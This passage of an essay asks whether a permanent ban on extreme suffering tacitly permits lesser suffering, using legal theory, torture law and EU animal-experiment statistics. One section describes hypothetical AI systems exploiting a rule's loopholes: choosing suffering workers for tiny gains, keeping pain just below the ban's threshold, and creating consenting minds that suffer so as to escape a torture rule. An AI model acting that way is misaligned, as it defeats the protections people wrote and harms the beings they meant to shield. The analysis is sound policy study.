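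*The Gaps in Legal Systems* (Verenich, 2017) distinguishes the same two versions of the principle. The weak version is a tautology, so it holds in every legal system, including those with gaps. The strong version is a norm that permits everything not forbidden, and a legal system may or may not contain it. The critics' second premise is therefore not true by logic alone, and holds only if "complete" means that somebody has added the strong version.

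Criminal law often follows the principle *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law". Von Wright thinks this can be read either as a limit on the authority's right to punish or as a permissive norm that allows every act not already forbidden. If the principle only limits punishment, a court could not imprison a farmer for causing moderate suffering that was lawful at the time, but parliament could forbid it from next year, tax it, or require a licence for it. If the principle is a permissive norm, causing moderate suffering is strongly permitted, at least until parliament changes the law. That permission would be permanent only if the norm were as permanent as clause A.

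Drafters could instead close the system the other way, by forbidding whatever the law does not permit. Without restrictions, this leads to a contradiction, because a law that permitted neither opening a window nor leaving it shut would forbid both. Von Wright shows that a restricted version avoids the problem by forbidding only *acts* that no norm permits, since one may always refrain from them. A ban on every way of causing suffering that the law does not list as permitted would be consistent, and it would protect beings that nobody has yet imagined. But the ban would be very broad. Its drafters would have to list every kind of suffering that dentists, teachers and parents may cause, and making the ban permanent would fix that list for ever.

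### Other routes to strong permission

A ban on further bans would more directly give strong permission for moderate suffering. If the drafters added "and no authority may prohibit any other suffering" to clause A, the law would forbid parliaments from interfering with owners of miserable digital workers. Those owners would then have something close to a right, in von Wright's terms.

Drafters could plausibly include such a provision to secure agreement. A government that expects to profit from cheap digital labour might accept a ban on torture in return for a promise that nobody will seek further restrictions. The critics' conclusion would then be true, because the drafters would have considered lesser suffering and protected those who cause it.

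An exception can also create a strong permission. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* observes that strong permissions in law often work as exceptions to general prohibitions, as when a law protects private data but allows someone to use them. Clause B forbids severe suffering unless it is necessary for a grave purpose. Its drafters must have thought about suffering for grave purposes, and a torturer could argue that they decided to allow it. A lawyer could reply that the exception only marks where the prohibition stops, but the torturer would still have a stronger argument than a farmer relying on clause A's silence. Broader bans are therefore also open to the charge of implicit permission. They leave less unsaid, but they often make exceptions, and an exception for torture is worse than silence about lesser pains such as toothache.

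### When courts treat a list as complete

The third premise, that people will treat a permanent ban as complete, concerns how people interpret laws. Lawyers have a maxim for this, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that mentioning one thing excludes another. For example, people infer from a sign reading "children under five travel free" that a seven-year-old needs a ticket.

The US Supreme Court relied on this maxim in *Esteras v. United States* (2025). American judges must usually consider ten factors when they sentence someone, including the need for just punishment. For decisions about whether to send an offender on supervised release back to prison, the statute lists eight of the ten and leaves out just punishment. The government argued that judges could still consider it, since the statute did not say "only". The Court disagreed and treated the list as exhaustive.

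The same court had refused to draw such an inference in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.* (2003). A statute required officials to assign retired miners to coal companies by 1 October 1993, so that the companies would help pay for the miners' health care. Officials made some assignments late. The companies argued that because the statute expressly allowed officials to correct mistaken assignments after the deadline, it ruled out late first assignments. The Court replied that naming one case excludes another only if it is fair to suppose that the legislature considered the other case and meant to exclude it. Congress had apparently never considered that officials might miss the deadline.

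By this test, clause A does poorly on ordinary moderate suffering, because extreme and moderate suffering belong to one obvious series and the drafters would have debated a broader ban and rejected it. Their published arguments for narrowness would prove that the omission was deliberate. The clause does better on kinds of suffering that nobody foresaw, such as a mild but endless distress peculiar to some future artificial mind, because drafters cannot have decided to exclude what they never imagined.

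A deliberate omission of moderate suffering shows that courts should not stretch clause A to cover it. To conclude that nobody else may forbid such suffering, a court would also need evidence that the drafters meant to settle the whole subject. Drafters may leave something out of a law because they approve of it, cannot agree about it, or want someone else to decide later. Supporters of clause A give the last reason, but a judge in a thousand years may not know that unless the text includes it.

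A permanent ban also need not be a complete list of what is forbidden. Most constitutions do not mention burglary, and no one infers that burglary is allowed, because everyone knows there is also a criminal code. The third premise becomes plausible when a permanent ban is the only law. Gloor's scenario in which each living person receives a planet or a galaxy would come close to this if clause A were the only rule there. Nothing else would protect the inhabitants from their owner, who would break no law as long as he obeyed clause A.

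Relations between states are an intermediate case, because international law has many rules but no world parliament to fill the gaps. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled on Turkey's prosecution of a French officer after the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship. The court found no rule against the prosecution and stated that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Lawyers still argue about how far this principle extends, but a government accused of causing moderate suffering would cite it. If clause A were a treaty, its silence would therefore be more dangerous than silence in a national constitution.

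### Hamilton's warning and the Ninth Amendment

A similar danger came up in the debate over the United States constitution, whose critics wanted a bill of rights. Alexander Hamilton replied in *Federalist 84* (1788) that such a list would be unnecessary and even dangerous, because it would contain exceptions to powers that the constitution had never granted. He saw no reason to declare that the government shall not restrain the press when nothing gave it the power to do so. Hamilton conceded that the declaration would not create such a power, but he argued that it would give people who wanted the power "a plausible pretense for claiming" it.

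Hamilton's concession fits clause A well. The clause would not permit moderate suffering, but it could give a pretext to someone who wanted to cause it. A farming company might argue that humanity had solemnly debated suffering, decided which kinds were intolerable, and left out the kind the company causes.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because Hamilton was writing about a government that was supposed to have only the powers listed in its constitution, so silence meant it could not act. Farmers, armies and the owners of computers can already cause suffering without anyone's authorisation, and clause A would take away part of that freedom. The pretext would do real damage only where it helped someone weaken existing protections, such as animal welfare laws, or prevent new ones.

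James Madison accepted that the objection was plausible but thought that the right wording could meet it. His draft, as the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 187* reports it, provided that exceptions made in favour of particular rights should not be construed to diminish the importance of other rights the people retained, or to enlarge the government's powers. It developed into the Ninth Amendment, which forbids interpreting the list of rights so as to "deny or disparage others retained by the people" (*Unenumerated Rights*, US Government Publishing Office, 2017).

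The amendment rules out the bad inference but does not identify the other rights. American courts have generally treated it as an instruction for reading the constitution and have rarely decided a case on it alone. A similar sentence in clause A would prevent a court from using the ban against animals, but would give the animals no grounds to sue.

### The Martens clause

The law of war has a provision for cases its written rules do not cover. Delegates to the Hague peace conference of 1899 could not agree on how armies should treat civilians who take up arms against an occupier. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed a declaration, which the conference put in the preamble of its convention on land warfare. In it, the parties state that they do not intend to leave unforeseen cases to the arbitrary judgement of military commanders. They add that, until a more complete code exists, civilians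 and soldiers are still protected by principles drawn from established usage, "the laws of humanity" and the demands of the public conscience. Later treaties repeat the clause in slightly different words.

The Martens clause states that the code is incomplete, which defeats the third premise for the laws of war. Unlike the Ninth Amendment, it also names sources of protection outside the text. But it is vague. When the International Court of Justice considered in 1996 whether international law forbids nuclear weapons, it called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but found no comprehensive ban. Lawyers still disagree about whether the clause creates duties of its own or only reaffirms duties that states already have.

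### A savings clause for clause A

A savings clause is a provision stating that a rule's silence permits nothing and leaves wider protections intact. One for clause A might read:

- Nothing in this ban permits, justifies or excuses any suffering that it does not forbid.
- This ban does not weaken any other protection against suffering, and does not limit anyone's power to create such protections now or later.
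- This ban gives no one any power over others that they would not otherwise have.
- The decision to leave lesser suffering out of this ban is not evidence that such suffering is acceptable.

A clause leaving lesser suffering to other laws would remove most of the support for the legal inference that the ban permits it. In *Barnhart*, the Supreme Court asked whether the drafters had considered the unmentioned case and meant to exclude it. A court asking the same about the ban would see from the clause that the drafters had considered lesser suffering and meant to leave it to other laws. The clause would also make the ban only slightly less exact, because nobody has to measure suffering to apply it. It should be as permanent as the ban, since otherwise a later majority could delete it and keep the rest.

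Even the legal protection has gaps. The text above controls only how people interpret clause A, so a separate law could still grant a right to cause moderate suffering or forbid parliaments to legislate about it. To prevent this, the drafters would have to add that nobody may ever give up the power to protect beings from suffering. A government might cite this second permanent rule to justify invading its neighbours or watching every household, which is why the draft also states that the ban creates no new powers.

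A savings clause also doesn't create the protections it allows, so if no parliament legislates for digital workers, they will be as badly off with the clause as without it. Drafters could borrow from the Martens clause and add that all beings remain under the protection of the principles of humanity until better laws exist. This might help a sympathetic judge, but it would return to a permanent text the kind of vague standard that supporters of clause A wanted to avoid. The addition seems better placed in a preamble, where it can guide interpretation without exposing anyone to punishment.

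The clause may also deter some governments from signing. A government that would accept a ban on torture only if its farms and data centres were safe from further regulation has a reason to reject the second line of the draft. Supporters would then have to choose between a ban with fewer parties and a ban that actually permits lesser suffering. Permitting lesser suffering is much harder to defend if the ban is permanent, because it removes the freedom of later generations that made the narrow ban attractive.

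### Licence outside the law

A ban can encourage lesser harms without legally permitting them. For example, when a community's only unchangeable law forbids one evil, people may conclude that the community regards other evils as tolerable. They may equally draw the opposite lesson. A law that protects chickens and digital minds from agony implies that their suffering matters, and someone who accepts this can hardly think that it stops mattering just below the threshold. Which conclusion people draw probably depends on the reasons given for the ban. They are more likely to neglect lesser suffering if they are told that only extreme suffering matters than if they are told that the ban is the least we owe to anyone.

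The ban may also weaken people's sense of obligation. A company that has spent heavily on complying with clause A may feel that it has done its share, and voters may think that the problem of suffering has been solved. This could happen even if everyone had read and understood the savings clause. Finding out how common this reaction is requires evidence about complacency, not an analysis of the word "permit".

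### What the ban leaves open to a powerful AI

The last way silence can permit moderate suffering requires no misunderstanding. An AI that pursues a goal as effectively as it can will use every option its rules leave open, whatever the rules were meant to convey. Gloor argues that, without an explicit preference against suffering, an AI would create minds that suffer for even the slightest benefit to its goal. Evolution has produced many sentient minds, which is weak evidence that some of the easiest minds to build can suffer.

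Suppose an AI obeys clause A perfectly and otherwise tries to maximise the output of its factories. It can produce 1,000,000 units with painless machines or 1,000,001 with a billion moderately miserable workers. It will choose the workers, because clause A does not forbid their suffering and the AI gives it no weight. If the AI counted each miserable worker as a loss of only a millionth of a unit, the billion workers would count as a loss of 1,000 units and it would choose the machines. A very small aversion to moderate suffering would therefore prevent such suffering when it brings almost no benefit, which a ban on extreme suffering alone would not do.

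A savings clause does not help here because it takes no option away from the AI. Whether moderate suffering is weakly or strongly permitted does not affect what the AI will choose, but it does affect whether people may lawfully stop it.

Clause A is usually not to blame for this suffering, because the AI would have behaved at least as badly without it. But a ban can also move suffering to just below its threshold. Suppose that a worker mind's output is proportional to the intensity of its pain, and that clause A applies from 9 upwards on a scale of 0 to 10. An AI that would otherwise have used ten workers at intensity 10 could get the same output from twelve workers at slightly less than 9. The ban would have slightly reduced each worker's pain but put two more workers in pain. If pain is useful, an AI has a reason to cause as much of it as the rule allows. Gloor considers it unclear whether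 such workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered, so this may never happen.

The amount of suffering also depends on what else the AI could do with its resources. Gloor compares an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that only wants to protect a single paperclip. The first has few resources to spare for anything except making paperclips. The second needs few resources to achieve its goal, so it can spend the vast remainder on research and simulations that might make its paperclip slightly safer. If those simulations contain sentient minds, an AI with a modest goal could cause more suffering than an ambitious one, and clause A would stop it only if the suffering were extreme.

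An AI that wants someone to suffer is harder to restrain than the indifferent AI discussed so far. In the LessWrong post *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggests giving each person a separate utopia, run by an AI that represents that person's wishes. A few basic rules would apply everywhere, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it".

Thomas Cederborg, commenting on the post, assumes that everyone obeys these rules perfectly and describes how they could still fail. Bob does not want to hurt anyone, but he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's AI may not torture anyone and may create only minds that enthusiastically consent to being created. It therefore designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a moral duty to exist. He suffers horribly because of the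 way his mind works, but nobody tortures him, so a test for torture would detect nothing. The AI can make many copies of him and keep them alive for a long time.

Clause A is better drafted than Roko's rule in that it forbids causing extreme suffering by any method, so creating OldSteve would breach it if he suffered extremely. But Bob's AI could design a version of him whose misery stayed just below the threshold, and make more copies. Giving moderate suffering a tiny weight would not stop this AI, because its goal is to cause suffering.

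Cederborg doubts that any list of rules can protect Steve from an AI much cleverer than the people who wrote them. People could close every loophole they can find and still leave those that only the AI can find, just as a prison they designed might not hold the AI. Cederborg therefore thinks preventing AIs from wanting to hurt people is more important, and suggests giving each person a say in which preferences about them an AI adopts.

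Roko replies that the loopholes matter only if the AIs looking for them are much more powerful than the AIs enforcing the rules, and that Bob's AI could be kept from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement, so the first point does not answer the objection, though the second might.

Roko concedes that some people will want to harm others in general, a problem that hiding Steve would not solve. Their AIs could adjust those wishes until they no longer count as torture, then create new people to suffer the milder harm. Roko expects this to seriously limit such utopias, because most people, given the resources, would want a world full of other people with themselves at the top. Roko sees no neat boundary between acceptable and unacceptable treatment, but suggests requiring informed consent, and perhaps also testing how much of a being's existence is miserable.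 Requiring consent would not have protected OldSteve, who gave it enthusiastically. The misery test might have, but it would also prohibit lives of long, moderate suffering, which a ban on torture alone does not cover.

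## Two existing narrow bans: torture in law and severe suffering in animal experiments

Governments have already banned the worst suffering in at least two fields. More than 170 countries have joined a treaty that forbids torture in all circumstances, and the European Union forbids experiments that cause animals severe and lasting pain. Neither ban is permanent, and each protects only some of the victims that clause A would cover. But both have been in force long enough to give some evidence of how officials treat suffering slightly less severe than what is banned.

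### Torture and lesser ill-treatment in the UN Convention

The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) deals with torture and with milder ill-treatment in separate articles. Article 1 defines torture by a set of elements that have to occur together, as UNODC's *The Convention against Torture* (2018), a teaching module for law lecturers, points out:

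- Someone suffers severe pain, physical or mental.
- The person who inflicts it does so intentionally.
- The act has a purpose such as obtaining information, punishing, intimidating or coercing someone, or it is based on discrimination.
- A public official carries out the act, instigates it, or consents or acquiesces to it.

The definition excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions.

Clause A has no conditions about purposes or officials, so it would cover a gang that tortures a rival, which Article 1 covers only if officials let it happen. It is unclear whether Article 1 covers a guard who torments a prisoner purely for amusement, because its listed purposes are only examples but amusement is not much like any of them. However, Article 1 probably has a lower intensity threshold than clause A, since severe pain need not be unbearable.

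Article 16 covers cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by officials that does not amount to torture. It does not define such treatment. The drafters defined torture fairly exactly but left the wider ban vague, much as supporters of clause A would expect. They also attached many more duties to the ban on torture.

| Duty of the state | Torture | Lesser ill-treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent it | Yes | Yes |
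| Accept no war or emergency as a justification | Yes | Not stated |
| Accept no superior's order as a justification | Yes | Not stated |
| Make it a crime | Yes | Not stated |
| Prosecute or extradite suspects found in the country | Yes | Not stated |
| Send nobody to a country where they risk it | Yes | Not stated |
| Train staff and review interrogation rules | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate suspected cases and hear complaints | Yes | Yes |
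| Give victims compensation | Yes | Not stated |
| Exclude statements obtained by it from court | Yes | Not stated |

Article 16 extends duties to lesser ill-treatment, "in particular" those on training, review, investigation and complaints. A government could argue that naming these four excludes the rest, but "in particular" suggests that they are examples. In 2008 the Committee against Torture, which monitors the treaty, held that Articles 3 to 15 all apply to lesser ill-treatment and that no emergency justifies it, but the United States disagreed.

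Under Article 1(2) of the United Nations Convention, the definition of torture does not affect any treaty or national law that "does or may contain provisions of wider application". Article 16(2) similarly preserves other laws against cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. One such law is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Convention cites in its preamble. The Covenant forbids torture and lesser ill-treatment together and does not let states suspend the prohibition in an emergency. So nobody can plausibly claim that the Convention permits lesser cruelty. A government can still claim that the Convention requires it to do less about such cruelty than about torture, and in particular that it need not send anyone to prison for it.

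### How the European Court moved the line

The European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment" in a single sentence, with no exceptions. Its court has to decide which term applies to an act, but the act is unlawful under either.

In 1971 the security forces in Northern Ireland used five techniques on fourteen detainees: forcing them to stand against a wall for hours in a painful position, hooding them, exposing them to continuous loud noise, and depriving them of sleep and of food and drink. Ireland brought a case against the United Kingdom, and the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases first, called the treatment torture. In *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978) the European Court of Human Rights disagreed by thirteen votes to four. It held that torture differs from inhuman treatment mainly in the intensity of the suffering,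 and that the word "torture" attaches a special stigma to deliberate treatment that causes very serious and cruel suffering. The Court found that the five techniques did not reach that level but were inhuman and degrading, so the United Kingdom had still violated the Convention.

The court lowered the threshold in *Selmouni v. France* (1999). French police had questioned Ahmed Selmouni about drug trafficking over several days in 1991. They beat him repeatedly, dragged him by the hair, urinated on him, threatened him with a blowlamp and made him run along a corridor while officers tripped him. The court unanimously ruled that this was torture. It said the standard for protecting human rights was rising, so acts it had once classified as inhuman treatment might count as torture in future.

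This change created little legal uncertainty, because police already had to avoid both kinds of treatment. It also suggests how courts would treat an intensity threshold in a permanent clause A. The wording of the European ban stayed the same, but judges changed its meaning within about twenty years. In 2018 the European Court refused to revise its 1978 judgment in the light of newly released documents, but in 2021 the UK Supreme Court thought that the five techniques would probably count as torture by 2021 standards. Animals and artificial minds might benefit if later judges also came to see more suffering as extreme. But the supporters of clause A want the line to stay where the drafters put it, and judges could also raise the threshold so that the ban covered less suffering.

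### The 2002 memorandum

American government lawyers raised the threshold. In 1994 the US Congress made torture committed outside the United States a crime, to carry out the UN Convention. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice other parts of the government normally treat as binding, sent the White House a memorandum on what this crime covered.

According to the memorandum, physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain that accompanies serious injury, such as organ failure, impairment of a bodily function or even death. Mental suffering had to come with psychological harm that lasted for months or even years. The lawyers took their standard for physical pain from laws on health benefits, which mention severe pain as one symptom of a medical emergency. Those laws describe an emergency as a condition that, without prompt treatment, could seriously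 damage an organ or a bodily function. The lawyers turned this description into a definition of severe pain. They also cited *Ireland v. United Kingdom* as evidence that harsh techniques were not always torture.

Under the memorandum, an act could be cruel, inhuman or degrading without being torture. The statute punished only torture, so interrogators who stayed below the new threshold did not commit this crime. On the same day, the office relied on this gap to assure the CIA that ten techniques would not violate the statute if interrogators used them on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. One of the ten was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning.

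The memorandum became public in June 2004, soon after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Jack Goldsmith, who by then headed the office, withdrew it that month. A replacement issued in December 2004 rejected the comparison with organ failure and death. In a footnote, however, the office said that it had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not think the new standard would change their conclusions. The techniques therefore remained approved after the office had dropped the definition that helped to justify them.

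Article 16 did little to protect the prisoners. When the United States ratified the Convention in 1994, it accepted the duty to prevent lesser ill-treatment only where its own constitution already prohibited it. In 2005 the office concluded that this duty did not extend to foreigners whom the CIA held abroad. Congress removed that limit in December 2005 with the Detainee Treatment Act, which forbids cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody anywhere. In 2009 President Obama ordered officials to stop relying on the interrogation opinions the office had issued since September 2001.

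### Whether the narrow definition caused the abuse

Some of the evidence suggests that the definition was only an excuse. Interrogators had already deprived Abu Zubaydah of sleep in the spring of 2002, before the memorandum existed, and officials consulted the lawyers because they wanted to go further. The lawyers also argued in the memorandum that the statute could not limit the president's power to direct interrogations in wartime, and that interrogators might plead necessity or self-defence. These arguments did not depend on how intense the suffering was, so lawyers willing to make them could have excused breaches of a wider ban too.

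US officials had to get around a ban that covered more than torture. US law already made cruel treatment of prisoners a war crime in some conflicts, but President Bush decided in February 2002 that the relevant article of the Geneva Conventions did not protect members of al-Qaeda. Similarly, British forces used the five interrogation techniques in 1971 even though the United Kingdom was bound by an absolute ban on all inhuman treatment.

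The CIA wanted protection from prosecution before it used waterboarding, and interrogators began within days of receiving the opinion. The memorandum removed much of the fear of prison that gave them a reason to stop. If the statute had covered all cruel treatment, the lawyers could not have reassured the CIA simply by raising the standard for severe pain. They would have had to rely entirely on presidential power or necessity, a much weaker assurance for an interrogator who might face a court under a later president. The narrow definition therefore probably made abuse easier to approve, although officials wanted harsh interrogations for other reasons.

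The episode is weaker evidence about moderate suffering, because waterboarding is hardly moderate and many people would call it torture in the ordinary sense of the word. The memorandum mainly shows that officials can exclude extreme suffering from a ban by redefining the threshold. They could do the same with Clause A, since "as intense as severe torture" is no more exact than "severe pain".

Officials can also stay below a threshold by judging each technique separately. At an event of the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, the legal philosopher David Luban described how interrogators combined hooding, noise, flashing lights, heat or cold, and sleep at unpredictable hours. Each may seem minor, but Luban argued that together they can break a prisoner's personality and leave him as submissive as a small child. His example was Mohammed al-Qahtani, whom interrogators at Guantánamo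 questioned for about fifty days. According to their log, they told him that dogs ranked above him and taught him to stay, come and bark. In 2009 Susan Crawford, who was in charge of the military trials there, told the *Washington Post* that his treatment had been torture because of how the techniques were combined and how long they lasted. She said that superiors had authorised all of them.

Luban suggests defining torture instead as a display of unlimited power over someone absolutely helpless, carried out by making that person suffer. He thinks pain alone does not explain the evil of torture, because women may willingly go through terrible pain in childbirth. His definition would cover a combination of minor techniques more easily than a test of peak intensity does. But it depends on what the torturer wants the victim to understand, so it would not protect a mind in agony that nobody is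 trying to dominate.

### Limits on suffering in Danish and EU laboratories

*From Unpleasant to Unbearable*, by Olsson, Nicol and colleagues, traces the idea of an upper limit on the suffering of laboratory animals to a 1992 statement by the Danish Animal Ethics Council, an official advisory board. Peter Sandøe, who co-wrote the paper, chaired the council and drafted the statement. The council argued that anyone who tries to see an experiment from the animals' side must find strong pain and other severe suffering ethically problematic, and it recommended a ban. The Danish parliament passed one in 1993, under which no animal in an experiment may experience "strong pain, other intense suffering or intense anxiety".

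The European Union adopted a weaker version in *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010). Article 15(2) requires member states to prevent any procedure that makes an animal suffer severely, if the suffering will probably be "long-lasting" and nobody can relieve it. The ban therefore doesn't cover agony that soon ends or that drugs could relieve. Under Article 55(3), a member state may also provisionally allow a banned procedure for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons, but must notify the European Commission. For laboratory animals, the Danish law resembles clause A in having no exceptions, while the EU rule is closer to clause B.

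The wording raised doubts before the directive became law. The European Parliament's *Parliamentary question* (2009) asked how long suffering must last to count as "long-lasting", and whether researchers would have to limit severe suffering to a few minutes. It also asked for an example of a procedure that would exceed the limit. The adopted directive does not specify a length of time.

Canada and the United States are less strict. Olsson and colleagues report that Canadian guidance calls procedures with sustained or inescapable severe pain "highly questionable or unacceptable", however important the expected results. Canadian reviewers can still approve them, and in 2017 such experiments involved 2% of all animals used. US rules set no upper limit on pain or distress. They require extra justification for experiments that leave it unrelieved, however mild or severe it is.

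### The argument for an upper limit

Olsson and colleagues hold that severe suffering differs in kind from milder suffering. Someone with flu can still enjoy the radio, and someone who has lost a leg may take up painting, but severe suffering leaves no room for anything else. They propose several signs of it: the suffering dominates the animal's attention, and the animal cannot be distracted or compensated, carry on a normal life, or fully recover even if its situation improves. Lack of control makes such suffering more likely. Animals that can end an unpleasant event fare much better than animals that experience the same event, for equally long and at the same intensity, but cannot stop it.

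These signs are useful, but they do not settle where the line is, because the paper joins them with "or" in one place and "and" in another. An hour of agony from which an animal fully recovers can be severe if one sign is enough, but not if all are necessary. A drafter of clause A would have to choose between these readings, and would presumably want the agony to count.

Severe suffering is also hard to measure. Researchers can often find out how bad an animal feels by watching what it seeks or avoids. For example, hens with broken keel bones prefer places where they previously received painkillers. But very intense pain disrupts memory and the ability to act, so these tests work least well for the most severe suffering. The paper suggests looking instead for apathy, withdrawal and the failure of several functions at once, such as sleep, appetite and social behaviour. It also proposes presuming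 that situations that cause severe suffering in humans cause it in higher vertebrates too, until someone shows otherwise. That presumption makes the ban easier to apply to a rat than to an artificial mind, whose situation may have no human counterpart.

The paper gives reasons why people with different moral views could accept a limit. Supporters of animal rights already reject harmful experiments. Others may accept milder experiments but think that people must never deliberately treat an animal in their care brutally. Someone who cares only about humans may want a limit because severe suffering could turn the public against animal research.

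The argument from consequences is the most relevant to the choice between a narrow and a broad ban. Although a person who weighs harms against benefits should in principle allow severe suffering whenever an experiment would do enough good, Olsson and colleagues expect scientists to underestimate harm to animals when they believe the work is important. Many researchers would therefore find a reason why their own project qualified for any exception the law allowed. Without exceptions, they would probably find another way to reach the same result. A ban on all experiments that cause any suffering would be even simpler, but Olsson and colleagues note that it might prevent too much useful research. On this argument, where to draw an absolute line depends on how much people would lose by obeying it.

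According to the paper, a limit does not have to block research on terrible diseases, because scientists usually no longer need animals to reach the worst stages. During the AIDS crisis, US regulators began to approve drugs based on blood tests that predicted the course of the disease, without waiting to see which patients died. Animal studies could use similar early signs. Researchers can also treat animals more as doctors treat patients. In a study of heart failure drugs, for instance, they could give the animals diuretics to keep fluid from filling their lungs. This would make the animals more comfortable and the results more relevant to human patients.

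Ebola is a harder case. For decades, researchers gave macaques lethal doses of the virus to see whether a vaccine or drug kept them alive. During the West African outbreak of 2014–2016, about 40% of patients died, compared with more than 80% in some earlier outbreaks, and patients often did better with prolonged supportive care. According to the paper, researchers may now be able to look for signs of protection earlier in the illness, but no comparable early markers exist yet for mental illnesses such as severe depression.

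Another objection is that some vital experiment may one day be impossible without severe suffering. The four writers compare this with torture. Someone who judges acts by their results may think that torture could be right in an extreme case, yet support a total legal ban because torture rarely produces reliable information and any exception would lead to much needless torture. The writers leave open whether a safeguard clause for animal experiments would fail in the same way, and say they may disagree among themselves about it. The American memorandum supports their worry about exceptions, since it offered interrogators a necessity defence as well as a narrow definition of torture.

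However, if the paper is right that researchers can nearly always avoid severe suffering, the limit may add little, because EU law already requires them to avoid unnecessary pain of every degree. The limit makes a difference in the few cases where severe suffering is necessary, and in those where researchers wrongly think it is. The argument for a separate ban therefore depends mostly on how often reviewers accept claims of necessity that they should reject.

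### How often the limits have stopped an experiment

The Danish ban has led to few known refusals. Olsson and colleagues mention toxicology studies that would have continued until the animals died, and experiments meant to produce learned helplessness, a state in which an animal stops trying to escape. Luban traces modern research on psychological torture to learned helplessness experiments in which the psychologist Martin Seligman gave dogs random electric shocks they could not prevent. Olsson and colleagues add that Danish researchers have probably changed or withdrawn other projects after informal talks with inspectors, or never submitted them. This is plausible, because a clear ban should discourage applications, but nobody has counted these projects.

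By July 2019 no member state had told the Commission that it had used the EU safeguard clause. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) reports that no member state used any of the directive's safeguard clauses in its first ten years. Officially, then, no laboratory in the EU needed an exception for severe, lasting and untreatable suffering during that period.

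Such experiments may have disappeared, or reviewers may rarely conclude that a project exceeds the limit. Reviewers have to decide what "severe" and "long-lasting" mean with only general guidance. The European Commission counts 363 bodies that evaluate projects in the EU and Norway, including 93 in Spain and 89 in France but only one in Denmark. It warns that having many authorities increases the risk of inconsistency, especially where each sees few applications. Researchers and reviewers also have little reason to describe a project in words that would require the government to notify the Commission.

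The experiments that remain legal give some support to this second explanation. One method of producing antibodies uses mice with tumours that fill their abdomens with fluid. According to the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026), laboratories classified about 95% of these uses as severe in 2023, or more than 34,000 uses of rodents, almost all of them in France. They also classified as severe 61% of the rodent uses in tests to find the dose or concentration that kills half the animals. Since no government invoked the safeguard clause up to 2022, reviewers must have either judged the suffering in experiments like these brief enough or treatable enough to be lawful, or not applied the limit at all.

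### What the EU figures show

Laboratories have to classify each use of an animal by how much the animal actually suffered. The "severe" class is wider than the ban. Under the European Union directive, it includes severe pain of any duration and also moderate pain that lasts a long time, so a severe procedure is often legal. "Non-recovery" means that the animal was under general anaesthesia throughout and never woke up. The European Commission gives these totals for research, testing, routine production and education in the EU and Norway:

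| Severity | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | Change from 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | 521,765 | 304,582 | 250,771 | −52% |
| Mild | 4,311,312 | 3,789,476 | 4,192,231 | −3% |
| Moderate | 3,169,559 | 3,599,739 | 2,930,132 | −8% |
| Severe | 976,445 | 784,048 | 703,461 | −28% |
| All uses | 8,979,081 | 8,477,845 | 8,076,595 | −10% |

Severe uses fell from 10.9% of the total in 2018 to 8.7% in 2023. If the ban had encouraged researchers to move suffering to just below the line, moderate uses might have risen as severe ones fell. This happened between 2018 and 2022, when moderate uses rose by about 14%, but in 2023 they fell by 19%, to below their 2018 level. The latest data could therefore have supported a critic of the ban in 2025, when the 2022 figures were the newest available, and a defender a year later.

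Such swings may have little to do with the ban. Research on animal welfare, for example, accounted for about 137,000 uses in 2018, 916,000 in 2022 and 542,000 in 2023. Changes of this size in one field can change the totals in every severity class.

The fall in severe uses may also have other causes. The number of animals used to test the potency of batches of vaccines and similar products fell by about 298,000 between 2018 and 2023, as alternatives came into use. In 2023, 18.3% of the remaining uses in these tests were severe. If the same share of the discontinued uses was severe, ending them removed about 55,000 severe uses, a fifth of the whole decline. The duty to replace animals with other methods wherever possible would explain that part at least as well as the ban does.

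Finland's figures cover a longer period. The Finnish Food Authority, Ruokavirasto (2025), reports 5,533 severe uses in 2015 and 2,361 in 2024, a fall of 57%. Moderate uses fell by 16%, from 31,105 to 26,061. But severe uses rose to 8,899 in 2016 before they declined, and moderate uses reached 40,884 in 2020. Again there is no steady shift from severe to moderate, but data on a few thousand animals in one country cannot rule out such a shift elsewhere.

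Judging whether the EU ban changed the amount of moderate suffering requires knowing what would have happened without it. The ban took effect in 2013, but the European Commission's comparison starts in 2018, so it includes no data from before the ban. The ban also took effect alongside the directive's other rules, at about the same time in every member state. Comparing Denmark, which has had a stricter ban since 1993, with its neighbours would not solve the problem. The Commission advises against comparing severity between countries because a country that does more safety testing will usually report more severe uses, whatever its laws.

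The classes are also coarse. A laboratory that replaced ten minutes of moderate pain with ten hours of it might report the same class both times, and a laboratory that began to judge severity more leniently would report progress without reducing any animal's suffering. The figures don't show whether the ban reduced moderate suffering, increased it or had no effect on it. They do count against a strong version of the critics' charge, that a ban on the worst suffering leads people to cause ever more of the rest, because there were fewer moderate uses in 2023 than in 2018.

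### The wider duties beside each ban

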